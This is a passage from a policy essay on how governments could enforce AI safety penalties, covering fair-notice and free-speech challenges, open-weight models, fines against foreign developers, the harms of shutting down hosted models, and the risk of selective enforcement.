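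A company could also argue that a law against providing "meaningful help" is too vague to obey. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), because the FCC had punished broadcasters under an indecency policy it adopted after their programs aired. But a company can't easily claim confusion when its own staff have identified the danger. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, the park argued that it lacked fair notice that its practices broke a general workplace safety law. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because SeaWorld's safety procedures showed that it knew of the hazard.

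An order addressed to one company gives even clearer notice. A numerical threshold would also help, though regulators would first need a reliable test.

The free speech argument is more uncertain, because courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, but allowed the restriction because of what the program did. A narrow order to block help with biological weapons would be easier to defend on that basis than an order to shut down the whole model.

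Reporting rules raise a separate free speech problem. In 2024 another appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A rule that made AI companies report when a filter failed should be easier to defend in court, because it would require facts instead of opinions on controversial subjects.

Even a court order that survives a free speech challenge can come too late. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

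### What can an open-weight developer stop?

Open-weight models make these penalties hard to enforce because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. A law could define "keep running" such a model as continuing to supply it, which would include offering the download, operating a hosted version, publishing updates, and selling licenses or technical support. A daily fine for these activities would be fair because the developer can stop them.

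The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that give others access to a model they operate, so a developer that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it. A large cloud company that hosted the same model could be covered, so the government could at least cut off the most convenient way to use it.

A developer's best chance to act on a danger is before it publishes the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman pointed out that the company couldn't recall the weights after releasing them. OpenAI also retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, to see what an attacker could achieve, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high capability.

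Congress could go further and require developers to host a model for several months and fix the problems that users and outside testers find before publishing the weights. This would delay some of the benefits of openness, including independent research on the weights.

Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered biological weapons material out of the training data for small models. The models then resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on that material, but could still use dangerous information in a prompt. Filtering may work better for a narrow subject such as biological weapons than for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

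Open weights make detection easier because anyone can test the model without the developer's permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office.

### Collecting from a company abroad

OpenAI is based in the United States, so it would be very unlikely to avoid a US fine over gpt-oss. A US court could probably also hear a case against DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, China, if it sold access to American customers. But courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so the US government would have to seize DeepSeek's assets in the United States or money that American customers owed it.

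Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU, has largely ignored fines from data protection authorities in several European countries. The authorities fined it for building a facial recognition system from photographs on the internet. The Dutch fine, issued in 2024, was €30.5 million.

The threat of losing access to a market can be more effective than a fine. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU can block a developer's models as well as fine it, and that its new enforcement staff will monitor Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. But after Italy restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over data protection, people there could still download the model's weights from other websites.

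Governments can also restrict what a company buys. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. It then agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its leadership and accept outside compliance monitors.

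The same threat would work against a Chinese AI developer only if it needed American chips, cloud services or customers, and it wouldn't remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Against foreign models, a government may get more protection from other safeguards, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

### When a shutdown causes harm

Switching off a hosted model can also harm people if hospitals and businesses depend on it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. Suddenly losing a widely used AI model could be similarly disruptive. It could also leave security teams without a tool for finding and fixing software flaws while attackers switched to an open-weight model.

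Partly restricting a model can prevent much of this harm. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider measures matched to the danger, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Moving to an earlier version helps only if that version's safeguards work.

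In the invented case, the company could block biology queries from the public but keep allowing them from approved hospitals and laboratories. In June 2026, the Commerce Department similarly let named organizations use Mythos 5 before it lifted the other restrictions. Companies would need to verify those customers before an emergency, since checking thousands of identities in one afternoon would be difficult.

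The US drug regulator has used this kind of compromise. The manufacturer of Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, withdrew it in 2000 after reports of severe complications and deaths. Some patients said nothing else helped them, and in 2002 the regulator allowed it back for severe cases under special prescribing rules. But Lotronex patients were mainly risking their own health, while a careless laboratory with access to a dangerous model could endanger many other people.

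### Too little enforcement, or too much

Officials may also hesitate to fine a company whose models the government uses, or be too eager to fine one they dislike.

Boeing is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in 2024 the Justice Department said the company had broken an earlier settlement over them. The department still agreed in 2025 to drop the criminal case in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The judge thought the deal didn't hold Boeing properly accountable, but concluded that he had no power to reject it. Boeing's military work may not have been the reason the department dropped the case, but outsiders had no easy way to check.

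In early 2026 the Defense Department, then a customer of Anthropic, labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US testing center. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The June order against Anthropic's models may have been justified, but Bullock points out that the company got no due process.

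Political control over testing could make such suspicions worse. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

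US courts offer limited help against selective enforcement. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A company that claims officials singled it out for prosecution must show that they spared others in a similar position. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made it hard to obtain the government records that could show this. Companies have a better chance if they can prove that officials retaliated against them for something they said. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing a group for its views.

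Congress could reduce the risk of excessive enforcement by requiring written reasons for each order and a prompt hearing before a judge, and the risk of weak enforcement by letting more than one government bring a case. In the 1990s, state attorneys general sued the tobacco companies while federal prosecutors held back, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. State officials have political motives too, and few have the technical staff to investigate a frontier model. But if federal officials were reluctant to penalize a company that supplied the Pentagon, a state such as California could still sue it over a broken bioweapons filter.
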